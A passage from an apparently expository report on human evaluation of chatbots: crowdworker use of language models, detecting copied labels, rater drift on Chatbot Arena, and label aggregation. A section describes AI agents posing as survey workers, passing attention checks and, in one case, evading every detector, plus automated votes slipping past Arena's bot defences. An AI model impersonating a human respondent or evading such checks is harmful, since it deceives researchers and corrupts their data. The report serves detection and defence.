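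Arena's defences include software that detects automated visitors, a daily limit on votes from each internet address, and a comparison of each user's votes with past voting patterns. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues got automated votes past these defences, casting only ties to avoid favouring any chatbot. Arena has since added its filter for abnormal voting, so the same test might now fail.

### Signs of language models in written answers

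In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 had seen responses they attributed to a language model.

This figure is a share of researchers, not of workers or responses, and one suspicious answer in a whole career would be enough for a researcher to be counted. The share was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience, who had had more chances to see one. People who worried about the problem may also have been more likely to answer the survey, but some researchers probably missed machine-written text that read naturally.

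Of the 44 researchers, 28 mentioned an AI-like writing style and 28 mentioned unusually fast completion. Nineteen had noticed overly fluent or generic answers, and 14 had seen several workers submit very similar text. None of these signs proves that a worker used AI, because some people write blandly or rush without it. Nine researchers had better evidence because workers had told them about using AI.

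Twenty-five researchers excluded the suspect responses, while six kept them without special treatment. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend analysing the data before and after any exclusions, because imperfect filtering removes some genuine answers and leaves some machine-written ones.

Other figures suggest that participants often use language models for written tasks. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a study in which 34% of participants on Prolific said they used them for open-ended questions. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), 45% of participants in a small trial on Prolific copied or pasted something on a page with such a question, though some may have been translating the question or drafting an answer elsewhere.

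### What carries over to ratings and choices

A click on "Reply A" has no writing style, so one of the two most common signs of chatbot use is unavailable. Speed is still useful evidence, and so is copying, because a worker who consults a chatbot usually has to paste the replies into it.

Workers also have less reason to use a language model for ratings than for written answers. A model saves most of the minutes it takes to write a paragraph, but a worker who doesn't care about quality can click a random rating faster than they can consult a model. That worker has more reason to use one when checks catch random clicking or when the replies take several minutes to read. The rates of model use found for written answers could therefore be too high or too low for ratings. They apply more directly when raters have to explain a rating in writing.

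### Finding copied labels without known answers

Agreement between workers can't expose copying, because workers who copy the same model agree with one another very well. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, developed a method that looks for agreement a language model can't explain. It has five steps:

1. The evaluator has a language model label the items, then groups the items by the label it gave.
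2. Within each group, the evaluator finds which pairs of labels two workers give to the same item more often than chance would produce. With two options, these are usually the matching pairs.
3. For each item that a worker labelled, the evaluator picks another worker who labelled it too. The first worker gains a point if their two labels form one of those pairs.
4. The evaluator then compares the first worker's label with the other worker's label for a different item in the same group. The first worker loses a point if these labels form one of those pairs.
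5. The worker's score is the average result, with each group weighted by its share of the items.

With two options, the score within a group comes down to a subtraction:

score = chance of agreeing on the same item − chance of agreeing on two different items

Suppose the language model prefers reply A on 100 items, while people prefer A on 50 of them and B on the other 50. Careful workers report the real preference 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Two of them agree on the same item 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and on different items about 50% of the time, so a careful worker scores about 0.18, the difference between the two rates. A worker who copies the model labels all 100 items A. This matches a careful worker's label half the time whether the items are the same or different, so the copier scores 0. A worker who clicks at random also scores 0. Raw agreement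 would rank copiers above careful workers, since two copiers agree 100% of the time.

Copying is harder to detect in practice because a language model can give different labels when it runs twice. Zhang, Pang and colleagues used five models, including GPT-4, to test the condition their method relies on. Among items that a model had labelled the same way, two people's labels still had more in common than a person's and a copier's, as long as the copier and the evaluator used the same model. When they used different models, more of the copier's agreement with people often remained. The method also assumes that workers answer each item either honestly or with little effort, so someone who forms an opinion and then blends it with the model's answer may go undetected.

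No real dataset records who cheated, so the researchers simulated cheating by replacing some workers in real datasets with invented ones who copied a model, clicked at random or usually gave the most common label. One dataset was MultiPref, the collection of chatbot comparisons that Jha used. When the copiers used GPT-4, the new method scored a randomly chosen genuine worker above a randomly chosen cheat 85% of the time, compared with 65% for raw agreement and 68% for a standard method that estimates each worker's error rates. On three sets of labels for offensive language, the new method beat its best rival by only one or two percentage points.

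Even at 85%, removing everyone with a low score would produce many mistakes. Some workers treated as genuine scored below the average cheat, although a few of them may have been real cheats in the original data. An honest worker who agrees with the language model on every item would score 0, just like a copier, and one with unusual tastes could score low for having little in common with other workers. As models get better at predicting what people prefer, less human agreement will be left for the method to detect. The method can't be applied to ordinary Arena votes, because each item has only one label.

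### AI agents posing as workers

An AI agent can use a website by itself, so it can do the whole task without a worker copying anything. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) tested one on 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, and it passed 99.8% of them.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey is much easier than keeping an account on a recruitment platform, where the company can check a worker's identity, device and history. They also distinguish agents from people who use a language model to help with their own answers. One of these critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Their distinction still matters, because an identity check that may stop someone from running a hundred agents won't stop a verified person from asking a chatbot for help.

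In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) measured how often respondents behave like agents. They gave a survey containing 12 checks to 211 people in person, to several AI agents, and to respondents from seven online platforms. Five checks worked well, failing many agents but few people. One measured typing speed, rhythm and pasting. Another asked questions that are hard for most people but easy for a language model, so a very good answer was suspicious. Two used instructions that software can read but people can't see, and the last was Google's reCAPTCHA, which scores how a visitor behaves. Attention checks weren't among the five. Some of the other checks caught hardly any agents, and some failed more than 16% of the people tested in person.

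Only 2.4% of the people tested in person failed any of the five good checks. Online, the share ranged from 6.0% on Prolific to 41.0% on Mechanical Turk. Not all of the online respondents who failed were agents, since a person at home may paste text or look up an answer.

A failed check is stronger evidence of an agent on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific. If all agents and 2.4% of genuine people fail, agents made up about 4% of the Prolific respondents, and roughly two in five of those who failed were genuine. Under the same assumption, agents made up about 40% of the Mechanical Turk respondents, and fewer than one in 25 of those who failed were genuine. These are rough estimates, because the 2.4% figure represents only five people out of 211.

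A study funded by Prolific also found large differences between sources. It flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The study used Prolific's own tool to look for text that a person probably hadn't written, so its rates aren't directly comparable with failure rates on the five checks.

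Agents that worked alone failed at least one check every time, unless their designer knew the checks in advance. One agent whose designer knew them escaped detection, but it took 22.5 minutes, against 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. A long chatbot evaluation pays more, though, and running costs may fall. The researchers advise varying the checks so that nobody can prepare for them.

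The best single check was of how workers typed, but evaluators can't use it in a rating task without a text box. They could ask workers for a short written reason on some items and record how they type it.

Suspect responses also changed the average answer to a rating question. When Zhang, Walatka and colleagues asked how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys, the average was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 in person. Without the suspect responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which didn't differ significantly from the in-person figure. But people who let an agent do their survey probably approve of the practice, so this question probably exaggerates the effect, and suspect responses might change ratings of chatbot replies less.

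### The standard checks

Most evaluations still rely on checks that predate AI agents. The evidence that agents pass a check is most direct for attention checks. The other answers in the last column are mostly inferred from what language models can do.

| Check | Mainly catches | May wrongly exclude | Would an AI agent pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification test | People who can't do the task | People who interpret a rule differently | Probably |
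| Gold questions | Random clicking | People with a defensible minority view | Probably, if the answers are clear |
| Attention checks | Skimming | Careful people who slip once | Almost always |
| Time limits | Rushed or abandoned work | Unusually fast or slow readers | Yes, at a human pace |
| Repeated items | Random clicking | People who change their minds | Probably |
| Written reasons | Empty or irrelevant answers | People who write poorly in the language | Probably |

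A qualification test measures a worker's ability before the work begins, so it can't show whether the worker later stops trying or someone else starts using the account.

Gold questions continue during the work, but a short set misclassifies many workers. Suppose a worker must answer at least eight of ten two-way questions correctly to pass. A random clicker will pass about 5% of the time, and a careful worker who is right 90% of the time will fail about 7% of the time. If a tenth of the workers click at random and the rest are careful, about 40% of those who fail will be careful workers, because there are so many more of them.

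Debatable gold questions make the result much worse. If careful workers give the official answer only 70% of the time, 62% of them will fail. Gold questions should therefore have answers that nearly everyone accepts after reading the item. But these are also the questions a language model is most likely to get right.

Attention checks test whether a worker is reading, for example by telling them to choose the third option. Missing one check is weak evidence of carelessness. If careful workers miss 3% of checks, 14% of them will miss at least one out of five. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that researchers designed these checks to catch human error, and that language models can follow complex instructions.

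A minimum time is useful when nobody could read the replies any faster. Two replies of 400 words each take about three minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so a choice made after ten seconds can't be based on all the text. It may still be correct if one reply has an obvious mistake in its first line. A maximum time is harder to justify, since it penalises people who check facts, read in a second language or get interrupted. The agent that took 22.5 minutes would have passed a minimum and failed only a maximum set below that time. An agent working at a human pace would pass both.

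Checking raters with repeated items requires no official answer, so it doesn't penalise unusual opinions. But it misses people who always click "A" or always promote the same chatbot, because their answers are perfectly consistent. Honest raters can also fail the check. In the experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, workers who labelled difficult texts twice agreed with themselves 74.2% of the time. If that rate applied to two-way choices, a rule requiring seven matches out of ten would reject about a quarter of the careful raters and accept about a sixth of the random clickers. Repeating clear items would separate the two groups better.

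Asking workers to explain their labels in writing used to be the recommended check. According to *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* (2024), researchers expected bots to produce ratings easily but to be detectable when they had to explain an answer. Language models have made this check largely ineffective. Asking for reasons may still make a careless person think harder, as Zhao and colleagues suggest for open platforms. But it also creates a new problem, because a worker who judged the replies honestly may use a chatbot to polish the explanation. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 22 of 120 respondents considered this kind of help acceptable.

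Pay affects who takes the work and how they do it. If a task pays $1, a careful worker who spends eight minutes on it earns $7.50 an hour, while someone who rushes through it in two minutes earns $30. Low pay per item therefore drives away careful workers. Some researchers in the survey thought that fair pay and meaningful tasks reduced the use of language models, but this was their opinion, not a test result. The drawback of a bonus for matching other workers is that it rewards guessing what the majority will say.

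### Experts who know the answer

Some researchers have experts correct the labels instead of removing raters. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Human or Machine?*, a study of AI systems that hold spoken conversations. Thirty-six graduate students in artificial intelligence listened to short dialogues without knowing whether the second speaker was a person or a machine. They rated that speaker on 18 qualities, such as rhythm and use of filler words, from 1 (strongly machine-like) to 5 (strongly human-like).

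Three experts in human–computer interaction, who did know which speakers were machines, then reviewed the ratings. They revised 29.44% of the labels. The paper reports an average change of 1.99 points, but its table lists this number as a root mean square, which is usually a little higher than a simple average. Li and colleagues take the revisions as a sign that expert review reduced noise.

The size of the revisions doesn't support that conclusion by itself. Experts may have heard faults that the students missed, but people who know that a voice is artificial may also hear it as more artificial. Suppose the students rated people and machines equally, and the experts changed 29.44% of the labels by 1.99 points, always toward the true answer. The average rating would rise by 0.59 for people and fall by 0.59 for machines, creating a gap of nearly 1.2 points where the students had heard no difference.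 This systematic bias would not show up as disagreement among the experts.

There is no evidence that the experts revised the ratings in this way, but the procedure can't rule it out. They changed pronunciation ratings most often, in 36% of cases, and a listener can hear a mispronounced word without knowing who is speaking. The risk is more serious because Li and colleagues used the revised ratings to explain why machines don't sound human and to train a model to distinguish machines from humans. Both uses require ratings that weren't influenced by knowing whether the speaker was a human or a machine.

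Knowing the answer is less of a problem when the label is factual. An expert who knows the correct date can fix a label that missed a wrong date. For judgements of quality or style, the experts should work without knowing the answer, and a second panel that does know it could review a sample of the same items. Any difference between the panels would show how much knowing the answer changes the ratings. Keeping the original labels would let others make the comparison later.

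### How often papers disclose their checks

Readers can judge these procedures only if papers describe them. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The percentages below are shares of all tasks.

| Detail in the paper | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers did the labelling | 46.7% | 25.0% |
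| Screening of crowdworkers | 24.3% | 17.9% |
| Training of raters | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Removal of labels or raters afterwards | 28.1% | 23.9% |
| Payment of raters | 28.5% | 48.0% |
| A specific rate of pay | 18.1% | 31.8% |

Reports of screening rose from about 52% to about 72% of crowdsourced tasks, though screening seems rarer overall because fewer tasks used crowdworkers. Both percentages are slightly too high because a few of the screened workers belonged to mixed groups. The figures for removing labels or raters are less certain, because two people reading the same papers often disagreed about whether a paper described any such step (alpha = 0.19).

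Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers evaluating model output, including chatbot evaluations, disclosed less about recruitment, training and quality control than papers that built datasets. Readers of the evaluation papers often can't tell whether the researchers removed random clickers or people who preferred the other chatbot. Some researchers may have made checks without describing them, and a description doesn't show that the checks worked. Papers could state in a few lines how many raters each check removed and why.

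## Changes in raters' standards over time

Drift is a change over time in the standard raters apply to the same item. A rater who passes every quality check may still judge the same reply more harshly in June than in January. Drift can make an unchanged chatbot look worse when an evaluator compares scores from different dates.

Scores can also fall for other reasons. Companies sometimes update a chatbot without renaming it. Chen and colleagues, who looked for drift in Chatbot Arena votes, cite an earlier study in which the model behind ChatGPT handled some tasks differently in June 2023 than in March. The rater pool may change, for instance if enthusiasts arrive first and sceptics later. Users may start asking harder questions. Raters also get tired, but fatigue builds up within a session and fades with rest, while drift lasts from one session to the next. The effects of the previous item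 and of anchors within a task are also shorter-lived than drift.

### Harsher votes on unchanged chatbots

To rule out changes in the chatbots, Chen and colleagues kept only votes between two "frozen" models. These were versions that a company had published under a fixed date, or models whose files anyone could download. Arena's public log contains 1,260,967 such votes from May 2023 to August 2024, covering 2,231 pairs of models. The analysis compares each pair only with itself:

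chance of a "both are bad" vote = pair's own baseline + monthly change × months since May 2023

The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18. This is a fast rise, given that they made up 17.1% of votes over the whole period.

Few pairs stayed on the site for long, and 92% of the votes date from 2024, so the trend comes mostly from linking many short, overlapping periods. As a simpler check, Chen and colleagues compared votes from May to October 2023 with votes from February to August 2024 for the 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes in each period. Voters rejected both answers more often in the later period for every pair, and the overall share of these rejections rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

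Across all of Arena's battles, including those with newer models, the share barely changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. Yet the models had improved so much that one picked at random from the August 2024 battles would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. Harsher voting roughly offset this improvement, so neither change is visible in the overall share.

### A threshold for acceptable answers

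Chen and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. A voter sees two answers of perceived quality qA and qB, and has a threshold r that an answer must reach to be acceptable. The voter presses "both are bad" when

max(qA, qB) < r

and otherwise picks the better answer. Suppose the answers are worth 6 and 4. A voter with a threshold of 5 picks the first answer. If the threshold rises to 7, the same voter rejects both, although the first answer is still the better one.

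A rising threshold for acceptable answers doesn't change which answer a voter prefers, but it can change the win rate among votes that still pick a winner. Suppose the stronger model wins 40 of 60 votes, and a higher threshold then turns 12 of them into "both are bad". If the stronger model had won 8 of those 12, its share stays at two-thirds (32 of 48). If it had won all 12, its share falls to 58% (28 of 48). Chen and colleagues predicted a stable share because people can compare two answers side by side without having to remember a standard.

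In 2024 the votes matched this prediction. The stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner changed by 0.00 points a month (standard error 0.13), while "both are bad" rose by 1.91 points a month. The 2023 votes matched it less closely. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, when there were few votes and few models, and then partly recovered.

A higher threshold should also turn some ties into rejections, since two equally good answers can both fall short. Ties fell by only 0.09 points a month, but the margin of error is just wide enough that they could have fallen at the same rate as votes for a winner.

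Drift of this kind can make models look more alike even if it leaves their order unchanged. In their ratings, Chen and colleagues count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger of two models wins two-thirds of the votes for a winner. If voters become harder to please and those votes fall from 64% to 50% of the total, the stronger model's overall score drops from about 61% to 58%.

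### Tests of other explanations

The next table shows how fast "both are bad" votes rose in different parts of the data. Every row compares votes on the same pair of models.

| Votes compared | Change per month, in points |
|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | +1.71 |
| Adjusted for the question's language, subject and difficulty | +1.63 |
| Easy English questions with no follow-up | +1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | +1.41 |
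| Downloadable models only | +2.12 |
| Models whose answers kept a stable length | +1.16 |
| Between one change to the voting page and the next | +1.03 |
| Same voter, seen over at least a month | +1.90 |
| Same voter on the same pair, more than a month apart | +2.30 |
| First recorded votes, by month of arrival | +1.25 |

The rise persisted when Chen and colleagues compared voters with themselves, which suggests that a changing rater pool was not the only cause, although the strictest version of this test rests on only 11,642 votes. Newcomers also became harsher: someone who first voted in August 2024 was 11.6 percentage points more likely to reject both answers than someone who first voted on the same pair in May 2023. They may have become used to better AI elsewhere before they reached Arena.

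The possibility that questions became harder over time is more difficult to rule out, because the log doesn't contain their text. A language model had tagged each question for features such as complexity and specialist knowledge, but the tags and other recorded features explain only about 2% of the variation in votes on a given pair. Chen and colleagues calculate that, if the unrecorded features changed over time in much the same way as the recorded ones, a complete set of features would have to explain about 23% of that variation to account for the whole trend.

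A frozen model can also behave differently if the company running it changes its settings, and a change in answer length may be a sign of this. Only eight of the 40 models that Chen and colleagues checked passed their test for stable length. Answers from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 grew by about 5.9% a month even though the model was fixed, so the questions or the settings had probably changed. Rejections rose more slowly among the eight stable models, but the rise was still clear.

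Arena changed its voting page 56 times during the study. The trend remained when Chen and colleagues looked only at the periods between changes, and the jumps at major changes were no larger on average than jumps at arbitrary dates. However, the share of "both are bad" votes jumped by 8.7 points around 7 August 2024, as traffic surged. A gradual change in standards wouldn't cause such a sudden jump, so new visitors or an unrecorded change to the site seem more likely. Without that week, the last in the study, the overall trend is 1.56 points a month.

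The researchers also tested whether seeing an excellent answer makes voters judge the next pair more harshly. Arena chooses the models in each battle, so voters can't choose which models they see before a given vote. Each extra 100 rating points for the better model in the previous battle changed the chance of a "both are bad" vote by −0.11 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.09. One strong answer evidently didn't make voters harsher in the next battle, so if exposure to better AI raises standards, it does so more slowly.

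### Voters known only by network address

The evidence about individual voters is weakened because the log identifies them by network address. People in a home or office may share an address, and one person may use several. Votes attributed to one voter may therefore come from different people at different times, and an apparent newcomer may be a regular visitor on a new connection. These errors could make a change in the rater pool look like a change within individual voters. They don't obviously explain why the trend appears in both tests, but they make it impossible to separate the two kinds of change cleanly.

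Votes also can't show whether people raised their threshold for an acceptable answer or started reading more closely. A voter who begins to check dates will notice more mistakes and reject more answers without becoming less tolerant of them. Chen and colleagues count both changes as becoming "pickier". Researchers could distinguish the two by planting errors in answers, because closer readers would report more of the errors.

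The cause is also uncertain, because the models on Arena improved at a nearly constant rate, and anything else that grew steadily over those 16 months would fit the votes about as well. The best test would be an experiment that randomly assigns people stronger or weaker chatbots to use, then asks everyone to rate the same saved answers. The data end in August 2024, and standards may have risen faster, slower or not at all since then.

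### Subtracting the trend in reference models

Evaluators can correct for drift without knowing its cause. They keep some unchanged reference models in the evaluation, measure how much the verdicts on those models shift, and subtract that shift from the verdicts on other models:

corrected share now = raw share now − (reference share now − reference share then)

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether answers from a pair of chatbots got worse between January and June.

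| "Both are bad" votes | January | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair being tested | 15% | 24% | +9 points |
| Reference pairs | 17% | 24% | +7 points |

The corrected June figure is 24 − 7 = 17%, only 2 points above January. If each percentage comes from 1,000 votes, the standard error of that difference is about 2.5 points, so the apparently serious decline could be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues tried this on 18 frozen models that had at least 10,000 votes each. Before the correction, 17 appeared to be getting significantly worse, and the average rise in "both are bad" votes was 1.40 points a month. For each model, the researchers then estimated the monthly shifts from pairs that didn't include it and subtracted them. The average rise fell to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

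This is good evidence that the correction works, but not that voters caused the drift. If everyone had started asking harder questions, the reference models would have received them too, and subtraction would also have removed that effect.

The reference models should also resemble the models being tested. "Both are bad" votes rose by 2.12 points a month for pairs of downloadable models and by 1.41 for pairs of dated OpenAI and Anthropic models. If those rates held over the same months, an evaluator who used the downloadable pairs as references for the others would subtract too much, and the unchanged OpenAI and Anthropic models would appear to improve by 0.71 points a month.

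Chen and colleagues suggest a stricter version in which voters judge saved questions and answers, so that the questions stay fixed as well. They also recommend asking voters which answer in each pair is better and whether each is acceptable. However, evaluators shouldn't always remove drift. If people now need more from a chatbot, the uncorrected figure better measures how satisfied they are today, so a platform could publish both the corrected and uncorrected figures.

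### Different crowdworkers on different days

Paid evaluations can vary over much shorter periods. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) ran an identical task on three weekdays, starting at about the same time each day. Three workers rated each of 200 human-written story fragments from 1 to 5. Agreement on grammar, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.21 on the first day, −0.03 on the second and 0.18 on the third. The average rating for relevance was 3.71 on the first two days and 3.46 on the third.

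No worker took part on more than one day, so these differences come from the rater pool and not from drift. Because a few very active workers did a large share of the ratings, one strict or careless person could noticeably shift a day's average. Carelessness was part of the problem, since the second day's average for coherence rose from 3.92 to 4.33 when Karpinska and colleagues removed workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story.

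Chatbots' rankings can be steadier than their average scores. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Ji, Graham and colleagues, 2022) reports two evaluations of the same ten chatbots on Mechanical Turk. Each worker talked to five of them and to a deliberately broken chatbot, in random order, and rated each conversation on scales from 0 to 100. The share of workers who reliably scored the broken chatbot lower fell from 69.5% in the first run to 56.0% in the second. Even after the researchers excluded the other workers, two chatbots' average scores rose by about 5 and 7 points between runs. However, the chatbots' overall scores in the two runs had a correlation of 0.969.

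That correlation was calculated after adjusting for how harshly each worker scored, but the adjustment made little difference, since the unadjusted scores had a correlation of 0.959. The chatbots also varied widely in quality, from about 29 to 52 points in the first run, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Closely matched chatbots changed places, and one moved from sixth to fourth.

The main remedy is to test every chatbot at the same time, as Smith and colleagues did for their single-chatbot ratings. An evaluator with a new chatbot should also collect fresh ratings for the old one instead of reusing earlier ones. For pairwise comparisons, Smith and colleagues spread the work over several days in different weeks, so that no single day's workers decided the result. They also collected ratings only during weekday working hours and limited each worker to one conversation per chatbot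 or, in pairwise comparisons, one per pair of chatbots for each question.

### Fatigue and learning

Raters can get better at a task as they learn it and worse as they tire. These changes are easiest to see in tasks with correct answers. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) follows people who each labelled 200 small images in a row. One person improved over the first images, was almost perfect for most of the session, got worse in the second half and then partly recovered. The researchers chose this person because the changes were very distinct, so the case is weak evidence of how common they are, but it shows that a rater's average accuracy can hide both learning and fatigue.

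Label quality can fall over the weeks of a longer project. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Agreement, measured with a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two students also gave longer runs of identical labels in the later batches, which may mean they were paying less attention. Working speed didn't predict agreement.

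The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three did so within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues think that students working at the same time were in a similar frame of mind, and they recommend having everyone finish each batch within a short period. But students who label the same tweet within a minute may also be sitting together and talking. The near-simultaneous labels also came mainly from the early batches, when the students were fresher. And if all the raters' standards drift together, a shared schedule will keep agreement high even though those standards have changed.

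Hidden repeats can reveal changes in a rater's standards that agreement between raters misses. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, the two readers gave the same label again on 61 and 67 of 80 repeated items. One reader found 5.6% of the recent passages annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so the change looks more like a new standard than fatigue. Because the items were in random order, the change affected every group of papers about equally, and comparisons between groups were more reliable than the rates themselves.

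In a chatbot evaluation, random order likewise keeps one chatbot from getting most of the ratings made by tired raters. Raters can do their early learning on practice items, and a limit on session length can prevent some of the later decline. None of these studies compared short sessions with long ones, so they don't show where the limit should be. An evaluator could set it by repeating a few clear items at different points in a long pilot session, then ending the real sessions before the point where answers began to get worse.

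## Combining labels into scores and rankings

Even rested raters with steady standards make mistakes, but a majority vote can correct some of their mistakes. Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote of three raters is right if all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), for a total of 78.4%. A majority vote of five raters is right 83.7% of the time.

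Extra raters help much less when they share a bias. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on three-quarters of the items but only 10% of the time on the rest, where most raters prefer the worse reply because it is longer. Each rater is still right 70% of the time overall.

| Raters per item | Majority right, independent mistakes | Majority right, shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
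| 3 | 78.4% | 73.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 74.6% |
| 15 | 95.0% | 75.0% |

Adding raters corrects scattered mistakes but not a bias that most raters share. If a shared bias makes each rater more likely to be wrong than right on a quarter of the items, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong on those items. Even if the majority becomes reliably right on the rest, its overall accuracy approaches only 75%.

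A pilot can show how many numerical ratings to average for each item. In *PainterBench* (2026), a test of language models' drawings, the researchers wanted the average rating to have a reliability of at least 0.75. This requires 3(1 − ρ)/ρ raters, rounded up, where ρ is the correlation between two raters' scores for the same item. An older collection of drawings had a correlation of 0.39, which would require five raters. The project's own pilot covered only 30 drawings, so the researchers planned for the low end of the margin of error for its correlation and collected 12 ratings per question.

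### More raters per item or more items

An evaluator with money for 1,000 labels could put one label on each of 1,000 items or five on each of 200. If the aim is to estimate how often raters prefer chatbot A to chatbot B, the squared standard error is

(K × variance between items + variance between raters) / total labels

where K is the number of labels per item. With a fixed total, a larger K can only increase the error. Suppose A wins 60% of votes overall, but its share varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The variance between items is then 0.09 and the remaining variance is 0.15. One label on each of 1,000 items gives a standard error of 1.5 points, and five labels on each of 200 items give 2.4 points. Averaging over items already cancels random mistakes by raters, so cancelling them within each item first wastes labels.

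Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, proved a related result for programs that sort items into two classes. Given a fixed number of noisy labels, the best way to find the more accurate of two such programs is to collect one label per item. The translation study *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* likewise found in practice that rankings were steadier with one rating per document than with two ratings on half as many documents.

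Repeated labels on the same item also bring diminishing returns. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measured how much each extra label improves predictions of a panel's labels. In EmoWOZ, a collection of dialogues labelled for emotion, the first extra label reduced the prediction error by 0.180 on a logarithmic scale and the second by 0.069. In all 15 budgets tested, spreading a fixed number of labels across more items did better than concentrating them on fewer, and the difference was significant in 14.

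Other research recommends collecting more ratings per item, even if fewer items are rated. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 responses per item can make a comparison of two models more reproducible than fewer responses on more items. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) also favoured using more than ten raters per item.

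The two camps mostly measure different things. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons between a model that reproduced human labels faithfully and one that got some of them wrong. On toxic social media comments, one label per comment worked best when the test compared only the most common label. When the test compared the whole spread of labels, 10 to 40 labels per comment worked best, because one label can't show whether people disagree about a comment. On the DICES safety conversations, however, even the test of the most common label worked best with 40 raters. These simulations measure how well a model imitates human raters, so they are weaker evidence of which chatbot people prefer.

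The best number of labels per item also depends on how long the item takes to make. If chatting with the bot to produce a conversation takes a person as long as collecting ten labels, then with the variances above, four labels per conversation reach a given precision in the least total working time. An evaluator who wants to check individual raters or find divisive items also needs several labels on at least some items.

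### The Dawid–Skene method

Majority vote counts a careful rater and a careless one equally. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published an alternative in 1979 that estimates how reliable each rater is without any known answers:

1. Guess the true label of every item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct for now. Work out how common each true label is, and fill in a confusion matrix for each rater.
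3. Use these numbers to calculate how probable each true label is for every item.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new probabilities, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

For each possible true label, step 3 multiplies how common that label is by each rater's chance of giving the answer they gave if that label were true. The label's probability is proportional to this product. Suppose good and bad replies are equally common. Two raters who are right 60% of the time call a reply good, and one who is right 90% of the time calls it bad.

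| | If the reply is good | If the reply is bad |
|---|---|---|
| How common such replies are | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First rater says good | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Second rater says good | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Third rater says bad | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.018 | 0.072 |

The probability that the reply is bad is 0.072 / (0.018 + 0.072) = 0.8, so the method labels it bad, contrary to the majority vote. When the method returns to step 2, this reply counts as 0.8 of a bad reply and 0.2 of a good one in each rater's matrix. This lowers the estimated accuracy of the first two raters and raises that of the third.

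The share of good replies can reverse the result. If 93% of replies are good, the same three labels give a probability of only 0.23 that this reply is bad. Most replies from current chatbots are acceptable, so a lone "bad" label is convincing only if it comes from a very reliable rater.

A confusion matrix describes a rater better than a single accuracy figure because it also shows whether the rater is strict or lenient. Suppose a lenient rater labels 95% of good replies good, but also 40% of bad ones. If good and bad replies are equally common, a reply this rater labels good has a 0.70 probability of being good, while one labeled bad has a 0.92 probability of being bad, because the rater rarely labels good replies bad.

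Estimating a worker's confusion matrix takes many labels. The matrix contains two unknown numbers when there are two possible labels, but 20 for a five-point scale. A worker who has rated 50 replies on that scale supplies an average of only 2.5 labels per unknown number.

### Dependent raters and correct minorities

The multiplication in step 3 assumes that raters make mistakes independently of each other, given the true label. Suppose two raters who are right 80% of the time call a reply good, and one who is right 90% of the time calls it bad. If good and bad were equally likely beforehand, the method estimates a 0.64 probability that the reply is good. But if the second rater copied the first, the second label adds no information, and the correct probability is only 0.31. Copying also makes both raters look more accurate than they are, because the method compares each rater's labels with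 its estimate of the true labels, which the other rater's matching labels helped determine.

The method can also treat raters as unreliable when they are right but in the minority. For example, five raters might label 100 replies, of which 60 are sound, 20 are obviously bad and 20 contain a false date. All five label the first 80 correctly, but only one checks dates. The other four label the last 20 good, so the first guess in step 1 is that these replies are good. The four then appear to be right every time, and the one who checked dates appears to be wrong about 20 replies. Repeating the steps changes nothing, because the matrices and the guesses are already consistent with each other.

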